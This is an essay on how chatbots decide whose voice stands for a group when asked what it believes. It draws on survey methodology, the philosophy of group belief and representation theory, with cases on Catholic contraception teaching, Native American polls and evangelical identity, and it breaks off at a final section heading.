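# Choosing whose voice represents a community when language models summarize group views

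## The question and the background it needs

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. People often ask chatbots what a group believes, such as what Republicans think of tariffs, what doctors think of a new drug, or what Catholics think of contraception. To answer, the model has to treat some people's words or survey responses as the group's, and the answer can reverse depending on whose it uses.

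A chatbot asked "What do Catholics believe about contraception?" could reply that they believe it is wrong. Pope Paul VI taught this in his 1968 encyclical (a formal papal letter) *Humanae Vitae*, and later popes upheld the teaching. The encyclical forbids any act intended to prevent conception but lets couples with good reason confine sex to the infertile days of the cycle. The chatbot's answer is right for someone who wants to know what the religion teaches.

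The chatbot could also reply that most Catholics see nothing wrong with contraception. A large majority of Catholics in the United States tell pollsters this, and the question asked about "Catholics" without mentioning the Church.

Or the chatbot could turn to well-known Catholics who have argued about contraception in public. Janet Smith, an American moral philosopher, has defended *Humanae Vitae* for decades in books and talks. Charles Curran, an American priest and theologian, led a public dissent from it in 1968, and the Vatican later declared him unfit to teach Catholic theology. If the chatbot relied on these two, it would probably answer that Catholics disagree and give each side's reasons. Those reasons are useful, and a percentage alone would omit them. But the answer would also suggest that the two sides are similar in size and standing, when the Church has an official teaching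 and most American Catholics don't follow it.

All three replies are defensible, and a user who gets only one of them, with no label on it, has no way to tell which it is. Four terms help to keep the possible voices apart:

- The official position is what a body with recognised authority in the group has formally declared. *Humanae Vitae* belongs here.
- Leader opinion means the views of people who hold office or prominence in the group, such as bishops, but also Smith and Curran.
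- Activist opinion means the views of the members who speak, write or organise most, whether or not they hold office. A parishioner who runs a busy blog about natural family planning is an example.
- Member opinion is the spread of answers that members give when somebody surveys them properly.

A community's official position can differ from the opinions of its leaders, even the most senior ones. Most members of the commission that advised Pope Paul VI on birth control, including bishops, favoured relaxing the Catholic Church's ban, but he kept it.

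### How often people ask

OpenAI analysed what people ask ChatGPT about religion and released the results in October 2026. The fullest press account, The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026), reports that ChatGPT received about 70 million religion-related requests a week over the year to September 2026. About 45% of these requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism.

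Those shares add up to 86%. The remaining 14%, nearly ten million requests a week, must cover all other faiths and any questions about no particular faith. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft. The question is fair, because someone had to decide what qualifies as a request about a given religion before the requests could be counted.

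The reported categories don't show how many of the 70 million requests are about what a group believes. Some 22 million requests a week concerned the study of religious texts, another 16 million concerned religious practices and holidays, and a similar number dealt with beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Within Christianity, nearly half the messages were about Bible passages and 13% were about worship, sermons or church practices. That leaves roughly nine million a week for everything else about Christianity, including contraception. So 70 million is far too high a figure for questions like the Catholic one, though the true number could easily run to millions. These figures cover only religion, so questions about parties, professions and ethnic groups are additional. OpenAI's researchers also reported that people ask ChatGPT to "help them understand how their traditions approach particular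 questions", which is very close to the example.

The figures count requests, which are a poor guide to the number of people making them. OpenAI's regular usage statistics, *Signals individual data*, draw on a sample of messages from accounts that individuals generally manage, so someone who writes fifty times a week counts fifty times as much as someone who writes once. If the religion analysis works the same way, a modest number of frequent users could account for much of the total.

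The figures also don't show the faith of the person asking. OpenAI presented the typical user as someone deepening an understanding of their own religion, but Christian Today pointed out in *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* that some requests could come from people learning about other faiths. This matters because a Catholic can compare a chatbot's claim that Catholics reject contraception with the views of fellow parishioners, while a Hindu student writing an essay on Catholicism may have nothing to compare it with.

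OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", and that this role belongs to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations". This is fairly clear about who decides whether contraception is sinful, but less helpful for describing what Catholics believe about it, because individual Catholics and Catholic leaders give different answers. A model that refuses to rule on the doctrine still has to decide whose view to put in the first sentence.

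### How an assistant produces an answer

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, including web pages, books, news articles and forum threads. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

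Suppose the passage so far is "Catholics believe that contraception is". A model with this training will favour the words that tended to follow similar phrases in similar documents. People's influence on the result therefore depends on how much they wrote and how much of it the developers kept. A Catholic who has blogged about contraception every week for fifteen years may contribute nearly 800 posts, while one who uses the pill and has never written about it is represented only where a pollster or journalist has written about people like her.

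A model at this stage continues text and is unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further. In one common method, human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and train the first model to raise the score the second one gives it. In another version, a model rates the answers by following written guidelines. Either way, the raters' preferences about one group can affect answers about others. If they tend to prefer a reply about Catholics that opens with the Church's teaching to one that opens with a poll, the model will probably become more likely to open with official teaching for Muslims and Methodists too. The raters may know very little about any of these groups.

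*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), identifies three groups of people who influence a model: the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowd workers who gave feedback, and the developers who made the high-level decisions about data and training. The models it covers are long obsolete, but its description of who shapes a model still holds, except that models now also supply some of the feedback.

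Many assistants can also search for documents while they answer, which is called retrieval. The software turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches some pages or passages, and adds their text to the question before the model writes its answer. Retrieval does not change the model's internal numbers. It can supply information too recent to be in the training text, such as a survey from last month, and it lets the assistant link to its sources so that users can check them.

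It also adds another point at which one voice can displace another. A search for "Catholic teaching contraception" will tend to return Church documents and sites that explain them, while "Catholics contraception poll" will tend to return survey reports. The assistant writes the query, not the user, and its wording may have determined whose views the answer represents before the model starts writing it. This can happen without anyone at the company having made a decision about Catholics.

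### What a survey of members can tell

That process doesn't include asking a cross-section of Catholics what they think. Measuring member opinion, in the sense above, depends on surveys that do this properly.

The standard method is a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A pollster might, for example, draw home addresses at random from a postal list. But an online poll that anyone can join attracts the people who care most, and nobody knows how likely anyone else was to take part. Similarly, a model's training text overrepresents people who like to write, to an unknown degree.

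Even when pollsters choose people at random, the group that responds is lopsided, because some people answer pollsters more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers as more than one response and others' as less than one. In an invented example, 30% of Catholics attend Mass every week, but weekly attenders make up half of the 1,000 Catholics who respond. If 40% of the weekly attenders and 80% of the others call contraception acceptable, the raw result is 60% acceptance. To restore the true proportions, the pollster gives each weekly attender a weight of 0.6 (30 divided by 50) and everybody else a weight of 1.4 (70 divided by 50), which raises the result to 68%.

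Weighting works only as well as the pollster's knowledge of the true proportions. The US census doesn't ask about religion, so pollsters have to get those proportions for American Catholics from other large surveys. Weighting by attendance also can't correct the bias that results if the weekly attenders who answered differ from the weekly attenders who hung up.

A sample also misses the true figure by luck. The margin of error measures by how much, and for a simple random sample the usual formula is

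margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving some answer and n is the number of people who answered. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, the true share would fall within the margin of the result in about 95% of the repeats. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters often quote that value for the whole survey.

A poll's margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people sampled, which makes small groups expensive to study. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* describes a 2026 survey of American attitudes to religion in AI answers that had 1,125 respondents. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin is about 3 percentage points. Roughly a fifth of American adults are Catholic, so such a sample would contain about 225 Catholics, and the margin for them would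 be 6.5 points. If three in ten of those Catholics attend Mass weekly, the sample has fewer than 70 weekly attenders and the margin for them is about 12 points. A result of 50% among them would then be compatible with anything from 38% to 62%. The sample would probably contain only a handful of modern Pagans, too few for any percentage to mean much.

Weighting widens the margin a little more. In the invented example, the unequal weights give 1,000 respondents about the precision of 862 equally weighted ones, which raises the margin from 3.1 to 3.3 points. The margin also excludes errors that don't come from random sampling, such as those caused by a leading question or a doubtful rule about who counts as Catholic. So if a chatbot reports "62% of weekly Mass-goers" with no sample size, the figure may be far less reliable than it looks.

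### Reporting a group's views and expressing views

A model asked "What do Catholics believe about contraception?" has to report a group's views, while one asked "Is contraception wrong?" has to take a position or decline. The two tasks are easy to confuse, partly because much of the public argument about AI and religion concerns the second. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking about the second when he said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", as quoted in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). Even if someone could calculate that average and a model matched it perfectly, the model could still misreport what Catholics believe.

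The Stanford researchers were also studying the opinions that models themselves express. They compared models' answers to opinion questions with the views of 60 demographic groups in the United States and found a large gap. Among the groups whose views the models reflected poorly were people who regularly attend religious services. It is tempting to conclude that those models would also misreport what churchgoers believe, but that doesn't follow. A model can give secular answers when asked for its own view and recite Catholic doctrine without a slip when asked for that. Stanford HAI reported, in fact, that asking a model to respond as if it were a member of a group moved its answers towards that group's opinions, which suggests that the models had absorbed something about the group that their ordinary answers didn't show. (The researchers warned that this kind of role-play can worsen polarization.)

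The consortium behind the survey of 1,125 Americans also tested whether models bring up religion unprompted. It put hundreds of real-world ethical questions, some from ChatGPT transcripts, to 14 models, including Claude 4.7, Gemini 3.1 and ChatGPT 5.5. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives some of the results. On questions about family, parenting and forgiveness, people expected religion in the answer 55% of the time, and the models mentioned it 10% of the time. For ethics questions, such as whether lying to a friend is acceptable, the figures were 45% and 5%. Newer models have since replaced these. Believers may reasonably object to the omission, but the test does not measure whether the same models would describe Catholics accurately to a user who asked about them.

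The two kinds of question could still affect each other. A model whose training has biased it towards one side of the contraception debate might treat Catholics on that side as typical. This would be worth testing, but the test would need a standard from outside the model. Such standards exist for reports, since anyone can compare a chatbot's account of Catholic doctrine with the text of *Humanae Vitae*, or its account of Catholic opinion with a good survey. Neither document can show whether the model's own view of contraception is correct.

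## What "the group believes" can mean and who counts as the group

The sentence "Catholics believe that contraception is wrong" leaves unclear whether it covers every Catholic, most of them or a vocal few. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, meaning a general claim about a kind of thing without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that "all ravens are black" and "most ravens are black" answer the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" doesn't.

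### Why the missing number misleads

Whether a generic statement sounds true depends little on how many cases fit it. People accept "Ducks lay eggs" and reject "Ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs. They also accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than 1% do. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) start from these puzzles in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* and test how people read generics about animals and about other people.

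Their experiments build on a 2010 study by Andrei Cimpian and colleagues. Some participants read a generic about an invented animal, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what share of lorches had them. The average answer was about 95%. Other participants learned the share first (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%) and then judged whether the generic was true. The researchers averaged the shares at which each person answered "true", and the mean of these averages was about 70%. This figure can overstate the share at which people start to agree. Someone who accepts the sentence at 50, 70 and 90% but rejects it at 10 and 30% scores 70%, even though 50% was enough for them to accept it.

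Cella and colleagues repeated the test with 213 American adults, telling some about animals and others about people on an island the size of Alaska. Each item gave an invented group a trait, such as large tonsils or a habit of sleeping under trees. The gap between the two tasks was about as large for people as for animals. In a supplementary study without generics, participants reasonably expected the groups of people to vary more than the animals. Participants who read generics showed no sign of expecting this.

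A writer can correctly read a poll in which 55% of a group agree with something, honestly write "they believe it", and still leave readers thinking that nearly everyone does.

The experiments used traits of invented groups, and a reader's knowledge of a real group could change the result. Cella and colleagues discuss one explanation, from Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman, in which a listener takes a generic to mean that more than some share of the group has the trait, and sets that share using what they already know. If this is right, a Catholic who reads that Catholics reject contraception will discount the claim, while the Hindu student writing an essay will not. The effect would then be strongest for people who know little about the group, who also have the most reason to ask.

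Some generics also express rules. People agree that "boys don't cry", although most boys do, because the sentence can express an expectation about boys. Similarly, "Catholics believe that contraception is wrong" can mean that the Church expects Catholics to believe it. In that sense, the sentence is true regardless of how many Catholics agree.

### Adding up the members

Philosophers have several theories of what it takes for a group to believe something. According to the simplest, the summative account, a group believes a claim if and only if all or most of its members believe it. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, quote a classic statement of this view by the philosopher Anthony Quinton. He wrote in 1975 that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are determined to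 resist them. This account corresponds to member opinion and fits opinion polls well.

"All or most members" doesn't specify who counts as a member. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, observes that a group's name can refer to very different sets of people. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is about Russians in general, while "In 1917, Russia believed Germany's demands would be less severe", said of the peace talks at Brest-Litovsk, is about a few diplomats.

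It is also unclear what share of a group must hold a view for the group to count as holding it. If 62,820,011 Russians thought Rasputin evil and 62,820,010 thought him good, few people would accept that Russia thought him evil. Pettigrew adds that the views of the rest matter. If 70% thought him evil and 30% had no opinion, the claim that Russia thought him evil seems true, but if the 30% thought him good, it seems doubtful. The stakes matter too, since a policymaker about to act on a panel's view may need a higher share than someone who is merely curious.

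The strongest objection to the summative account is that a group can hold a view that none of its members hold. In Pettigrew's example, every juror privately believes that a defendant is guilty, on the strength of evidence that the judge has ruled inadmissible. The jurors set that evidence aside, as the judge told them to, and find the defendant not guilty. Pettigrew thinks it correct to say that the jury believes the defendant innocent. (A lawyer might prefer to say that the jury found the case unproven, but that isn't what the jurors privately think either.)

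The summative account also handles the opposite case awkwardly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a philosophy department in which every member thinks eating meat is immoral but keeps quiet for fear of how the others would react. The account implies that the department believes eating meat is immoral, even though no member knows that the others agree.

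These cases show that the summative account fails as a theory of all group belief. They are much weaker objections to it as a reading of "Catholics believe", because "Catholics" is a plural noun that refers to people. "The Catholic Church believes" refers to an institution, but people easily switch between the two phrases. *Group belief*, an Oxford University Press blog post, gives the example of "the Catholic Church believing that the Pope is infallible". The first reader to comment objected that *Catholics* don't believe this, because the doctrine covers only certain formal pronouncements. The objection is about doctrine, but it refers to the Church's members instead of the Church.

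A head-count also includes beliefs that have nothing to do with the group. Most Catholics believe that Paris is in France, but nobody would call this a Catholic belief. Shokri proposes that a sufficient majority must hold the belief in light of considerations about the group, and must also think that most other members do the same. This excludes the belief about Paris, but it also makes group belief hard to measure, since most polls don't record why people hold a view or how common they think it is.

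### What members agree to hold together

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert set out the main rival to the summative account in *Modelling collective belief* (1987). She called it joint acceptance and later developed it in terms of joint commitment. Roughly, people collectively believe something when they have jointly committed to believe it "as a body", meaning to speak and act together as a single believer would.

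The commitment arises when everyone involved openly shows they are ready for it. It can be very casual. Joe says "Lovely day!" and Karen, to be agreeable, says "Yes, indeed!" When they meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him "We think it's a lovely day". Gilbert and Pilchman argue that Karen is right about what "we" think even if she and Joe both privately feel cold.

Members normally can't withdraw from such a commitment on their own, and each owes it to the others to keep to it. This explains why members rebuke a colleague who contradicts the agreed view in public, and why a dissenter begins with "Personally, I doubt whether...". Private opinions that happen to coincide create no such obligation. Members can also authorise a leader to commit them. If they have agreed to believe as a body whatever their leader declares in a certain setting, and the leader declares there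 that eating meat is wrong, they are all committed, including any who haven't heard about it.

Some critics, whom Gilbert calls rejectionists, reply that this is acceptance and not belief. A lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a closing speech without believing it. People can decide what to accept in this way, but not what to believe. Gilbert and Pilchman answer with an example in which one of six strangers in a train compartment says that it is far too stuffy and the others murmur agreement. In Gilbert's view, the strangers first become a group through this agreement, so there was no earlier group that could have decided to accept anything. Gilbert and Pilchman add that philosophers formed their idea of belief by studying individuals and shouldn't assume that it carries over to groups.

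This argument is partly about a word, and a chatbot could avoid it by writing that an organisation "holds the position". Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, has a more serious objection, which Oxford University Press illustrates with a slightly fictionalised case. The directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept, as the company's official position, that neither is true, and they publish this in their advertising. By Gilbert's account, the company now believes its own advertisements and so isn't lying, although it plainly is.

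Pettigrew replies that a company might believe the claim in one sense, if its official procedures produced that result, and still be to blame. He compares it to a person who pours a guest a drink, sees a message warning that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit, and serves the drink without reading which one. On this account the company is guilty of negligence, but "they lied" still seems the better description. Someone reporting on a group can use joint acceptance to describe its official position, but not as evidence that anyone holds that position sincerely.

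### What leaders believe and what spokespeople assert

Lackey's own account goes back to what people actually believe, but counts only some of them. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a blog post with the same title as Pettigrew's paper, states it in terms of a group's "operative members", roughly those whose role gives them authority over the matter in question. The group believes a claim if and only if:

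- a significant percentage of the operative members believe it, and
- their reasons for believing it, added together, are not substantively incoherent.

This gives the right result for the tobacco company. The directors believe for the same reasons that smoking is dangerous, so the company believes it too, and its advertisements are lies.

Pettigrew attacks the second condition. He imagines a science in which everyone accepts the same theory over its rival. Half the scientists think their theory is simpler, the rival explains more, and simplicity matters most. The other half think the rival is simpler, their theory explains more, and explanation matters most. Their reasons contradict each other on every point, so on Lackey's account the scientific community doesn't believe the theory, even though the whole community funds it, teaches it and hires people to work on it. This objection is strong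 because broad agreement for conflicting reasons is common in politics and religion. For example, one Catholic may accept contraception because she thinks the Church can change its teaching, and another because he thinks it can't and no longer follows that teaching.

Lackey treats what a group asserts as a separate matter from what it believes. In her account the usual way for a group to assert something is through a spokesperson, who must have authority to speak for it on the subject, must intend to convey the claim, and must be speaking in that role. The spokesperson needn't be a member. Suppose Philip Morris hires one to maintain that smoking is safe, and a reporter asks about a disease that nobody at the company has heard of. If the spokesperson says that smoking doesn't cause it, the company has asserted this, although no member has any belief about it. A spokesperson who tells his wife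 on holiday that the company ignored the science speaks only for himself. (Whether someone's authority to speak is also deserved is an ethical question, and Lackey leaves it aside here.)

The philosopher Marsili argues that Lackey's conditions for group assertion don't distinguish assertions from other speech acts, or lies from merely misleading statements. A company's carefully worded hint would then count the same as a flat denial. Lackey also recognises a second kind of group assertion, in which members coordinate their actions, as when stranded tourists spell out "We need help" in the sand. Garibay Garcia rejects this division in *Authority and group assertion*, arguing that it doesn't give the conditions a group assertion must meet.

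Despite these difficulties, the distinction between belief and assertion is useful. *Humanae Vitae* is an assertion by the Catholic Church, issued by someone with the authority to make it. A chatbot can report it by writing that the Church "teaches" that contraception is wrong, without deciding what any bishop privately thinks.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Counting members' opinions has a problem even when everyone agrees on who the members are. In a hypothetical group of doctors considering a new drug, all agree that doctors should prescribe it if and only if it works and is safe. The group is split into three equal factions.

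| | The drug works | The drug is safe | Doctors should prescribe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Last third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a pollster asks doctors whether a drug is effective and whether it is safe, two-thirds will say yes to each question, and a newspaper may report that doctors consider the drug safe and effective. If a pollster asks whether they would prescribe it, two-thirds will say no. Both polls could be accurate. Each doctor's views are consistent, but the majority views conflict because only a third of the doctors believe the drug is both safe and effective.

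List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They take the pattern from legal scholars, who noticed it in courts where judges vote both on the elements of a case and on the verdict. In their starker workplace example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority agrees that the danger is serious, a majority that the device works and a majority that the loss is bearable, yet all three oppose the sacrifice.

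List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns the members' judgments into a group's judgments, and ask it to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual views.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the rule treats every proposition in the same way, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.

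They also require the group's judgments to be rational. The group must accept each proposition or its negation (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept whatever follows from what it accepts (deductive closure). No rule can satisfy all of these requirements.

Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many of the three factions accept it. Two factions accept each of "the drug works", "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not both", so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If the group accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects "the drug is not both", completeness forces it to accept that the drug is both effective and safe, and therefore that the drug works, which it has just rejected.

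A group therefore has to give something up. It can name an authority to decide, which abandons anonymity. It can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, which abandons systematicity. It can require a larger majority and take no position when neither side reaches it. List and Pettit show that with three propositions, a threshold of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, but the doctors would then have no collective view on any of them. Majority voting also works if the members happen to line up on a single left-to-right scale, with the supporters of each proposition all to one side of its opponents, because an odd-numbered group then always adopts the views of the person in the middle.

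Pettigrew gives a case in which the group's view should clearly follow from the majority view on each premise. A hundred testers watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through a hundred safety tests, and each wrongly thinks the batch failed one test, a different one for each tester. None of them believes the batch is safe, but for each test, 99 of the 100 believe the batch passed, and it would be perverse to throw it away. Someone drawing on doctors' expertise might likewise care most about their views on whether the drug works and whether it is safe. Someone forecasting next year's prescriptions needs the last column, which shows whether doctors would prescribe it. A language model that has seen only the first two poll results may infer that most doctors would prescribe the drug, but this reasoning, though sound for one doctor, is a mistake for a group.

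### Groups with and without a way to decide

Which of these accounts applies depends on how the group is organised. Some groups, such as the Catholic Church, have an office that can settle what the group teaches. The Governing Body of the Jehovah's Witnesses has a similar role. These groups' official positions fit List and Pettit's authority strategy and Lackey's account of spokespeople. Gilbert's case of members who authorise a leader also comes close, but it fits less well where people joined as babies and never openly agreed to anything.

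Pettigrew's alternative avoids this difficulty. He argues that some groups have a view simply because the rules for determining it were followed, whether or not anyone would describe the group as an agent with a mind. These rules can give different weight to statements by the same person. A pope's encyclical counts for more than his remarks to reporters on a plane, so a chatbot that quotes the remarks as Catholic teaching has misapplied the Church's procedure.

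Other groups elect bodies that vote on policy. The American Medical Association has a House of Delegates, the United Methodist Church has a General Conference, and political parties adopt platforms. Gilbert's account fits these groups best, since delegates openly agree to let the result stand as the body's view. But a vote commits only the body that held it. Most American doctors don't belong to the American Medical Association, so its policy isn't automatically "what doctors believe". The Southern Baptist Convention's resolutions don't even bind its own congregations, which govern themselves.

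Voting bodies are also the most exposed to the discursive dilemma, because they vote on issues one at a time. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut all other spending. A model that combines the three resolutions into one coherent philosophy may describe a view that no majority ever held.

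Some groups, including most ethnic groups, Sunni Muslims and atheists, have neither an office nor a vote to settle the group's position. A Sunni mufti can issue a fatwa, which is a legal opinion, and another mufti can disagree. Al-Azhar in Cairo has great prestige as a centre of Sunni learning but can't bind a Muslim in Indonesia. Sunni jurists do treat scholarly consensus as a source of law, and no Sunni school disputes that there are five daily prayers, but where scholars differ, no procedure determines *the* Sunni position. Atheists don't even have a shared body of texts, and organisations such as American Atheists speak at most for their members.

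Apart from reporting what particular people said, the summative account is usually the only option for these groups. Gilbert's account requires an open agreement, which they never made, and Lackey's account requires operative members, which they lack because nobody holds an office. Pettigrew's example, "The LGBT+ community believes that marriage equality is a priority", may well be true as a summary of most members' opinions. But the word "community" suggests an organisation, so a listener may conclude that there are rules for forming its view and people appointed to announce it.

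Two errors can follow, and Pettigrew finds both in the political scientist Adolph Reed's 1990s writing about the phrase "the Black community". First, the listener may accept whoever claims to be the spokesperson. Second, the listener may wonder how that person could know what everyone thinks without asking them, and conclude that they must all think alike. Pettigrew advises against ascribing beliefs to groups where misunderstanding is likely, and recommends writing out the intended meaning instead, even though this takes more words.

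### Who counts as Native American

Counting how many members of a group hold a view requires a rule for who counts as a member. Three surveys of Native Americans show how much the result can depend on that rule and how hard it is to isolate the rule's effect. All three asked about the Washington Redskins, an American football team whose name many people consider a slur. The team dropped the name in July 2020.

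The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg survey published its result in 2004, and *The Washington Post* repeated the question in 2016. The psychologist Stephanie Fryberg and colleagues published a study with a different design in 2020.

| | Annenberg, 2004 | Washington Post, 2016 | Fryberg and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 768 people by telephone, excluding Alaska and Hawaii | 504 people by telephone, all states | 1,021 people from an online panel |
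| Who counted | People who called themselves Native American | People who called themselves Native American | The same, with further questions about identity and tribal life |
| Wording | Is the name offensive, "or doesn't it bother you?" | The same question | Degrees of agreement with statements about the name and mascots |
| Offended | 9% | 9% | 49% |
| Not bothered | 90% | 90% | 38% |

Chance can't explain a difference of 40 points, because the margin of error was about 2 points for the Annenberg result and 5.5 for the *Post*'s. The basic definition of membership can't explain it either, because all three surveys let people identify themselves as members.

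The wording probably matters. The telephone question offered two answers that aren't opposites, since a person can think a name offensive but no longer be bothered by it. Fryberg and colleagues offered a scale with a midpoint, which accounts for the 13% in neither row. People may also answer a stranger on the telephone differently from an online form, and opinions may have shifted between 2016 and 2020. The online panel also has a weakness, because its members had signed up to take surveys and so weren't a probability sample.

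In the 2020 study, whether a majority was offended by the name depended on who was counted. Slightly less than half of the full sample were offended, compared with 52% of participants with a tribal affiliation and 67% of those who often took part in tribal cultural practices. The *Post*, however, found broadly similar answers across age, education, party and distance from a reservation. The two studies therefore differ on whether people with closer ties to Native life were more likely to be offended, and a stricter definition of the group might not have changed the 2016 result much.

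Critics of the telephone polls objected that anyone could claim to be Native American, including people whose only connection was a family story about a Cherokee great-grandmother. Definitions vary widely. The 2020 US census counted 3.7 million people who gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 9.7 million who gave it alone or with another race. Tribal citizenship is narrower, and each tribe sets its own rules. The Cherokee Nation requires descent from someone on a roll compiled around 1900, with no minimum share of ancestry, while the Navajo Nation requires at least one-quarter Navajo ancestry.

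Tribal citizenship looks like the most principled test, because it lets Native nations decide who belongs to them. But it excludes people who grew up in a tribal community and don't meet the ancestry rule. Counting only those who take part in cultural practices excludes far more people and lets the most engaged members answer for the rest. Someone may have good reasons to want the view of those members in particular, but the report should then describe it as the view of "engaged Native Americans".

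### Who counts as an evangelical

Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and spreading the faith. They have no membership roll, and American researchers identify them in three main ways.

The simplest way to decide who belongs to a group is to ask people. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 24% of American adults were Protestants who called themselves born-again or evangelical. Pew also sorts people by denomination, and its large 2023–24 survey put 23% in evangelical churches. The totals are close, but the two methods don't count all the same people. Sorting by denomination includes Southern Baptists who don't call themselves evangelical and leaves out Methodists who do. Pew puts historically Black denominations in a separate category, about 5% of adults, although many of their members hold evangelical beliefs.

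The third method is to ask about those beliefs. Lifeway Research, a Christian pollster, worked with the National Association of Evangelicals on a test with four statements, including that the Bible is the highest authority for what a person believes and that only those who trust in Jesus alone receive eternal salvation. A respondent must strongly agree with all four to pass. In 2017 about 15% of Americans passed, while 24% called themselves evangelical. The Barna Group, another Christian pollster, has used a stricter nine-part test, which fewer than one in ten Americans pass.

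The two groups share a name but only partly overlap. Only 45% of Lifeway's self-described evangelicals passed the belief test, and 69% of those who passed it called themselves evangelical. Roughly 11% of Americans were evangelical in both senses. White people made up 70% of the self-described group but 58% of those who passed the test.

Who counts as evangelical can greatly change the political picture. Exit polls in 2016 found that about 80% of white voters who called themselves born-again or evangelical had chosen Donald Trump, and many people remember this as the evangelical vote. Shortly before that election, Lifeway asked Americans of all races who had passed its test of evangelical belief how they planned to vote. It found 45% for Trump and 31% for Hillary Clinton. Trump led by 65% to 10% among the white respondents, while Clinton led by 62% to 15% among the rest. Part of the difference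 from the exit polls comes from timing, since some of Lifeway's respondents were still undecided or preferred another candidate, but the 80% figure also leaves out everyone who isn't white.

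## What gives someone standing to speak for a group

A survey can measure what share of evangelicals agree with a statement, but it seldom records their reasons, and many groups are too small or scattered to survey well. People who describe a group therefore often quote individuals. Political theorists have long argued about what entitles one person to speak for others, but they mostly began with elected politicians, whose standing is easier to explain.

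### Elected representatives and everyone else

The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin set the terms of the modern debate in her 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. One view she examined concerns only how representatives get and keep their positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains its two parts. Authorisation is the process that gives representatives their standing, such as an election. Accountability is the ability of the people they represent to punish them, usually by voting them out. An American senator has both, but neither measures how well the senator does the job. A senator who badly misjudges what voters think remains their representative until the next election.

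Pitkin discussed whether representatives resemble the people they represent (descriptive representation), whether those people accept them as a symbol (symbolic representation), and whether they act in those people's interest (substantive representation). A representative can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A Catholic bishop is male, celibate and usually over fifty, so he resembles few American Catholics, but he may still act in their interest.

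Most people whom reporters and chatbots quote on behalf of a community have neither authorisation nor accountability of this kind. Catholics didn't elect Janet Smith or Charles Curran, the two campaigners on contraception, and can't vote them out. Young people didn't elect Greta Thunberg to speak for her generation at the United Nations either. Yet these speakers change what outsiders believe about Catholics or the young, which suggests that they represent more than themselves. A theory built around elections can't explain how they do this.

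Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, proposed that representation is something people claim, whether or not anyone elected them. A claim has five parts. A maker offers an audience a subject, who stands for an object, which is related to a referent. Suppose a campaigner tells reporters that she speaks for Catholic women and that they are grateful for the Church's teaching on contraception. She is both the maker and the subject, and the reporters are the audience. The object is her picture of Catholic women as grateful, and the referent is the women themselves.

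It helps to distinguish a group from a representative's portrayal of it. Saward criticised Pitkin for assuming that the represented are already known and that a representative simply passes on information about them. He argued that would-be representatives choose how to portray their constituents, and that every portrayal is selective. In Britain's 2005 election, for example, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, but Saward thought the vote didn't support this.

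People can dispute how a claim portrays them, which Saward calls "reading back". They may find this hard, because the claim can keep them from being heard, and small elites often have the best access to the means of making claims. Saward later argued that the people represented should have the final say on whether a claim is acceptable.

His approach gives anyone who wants to report opinions accurately little to check a claim against, because he denies that theorists can know what the represented want independently of claims about them. That denial is plausible for a new issue that few people have thought about, but less plausible for contraception, since most adult Catholics have had to make their own decision about it.

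### How an audience creates a spokesperson

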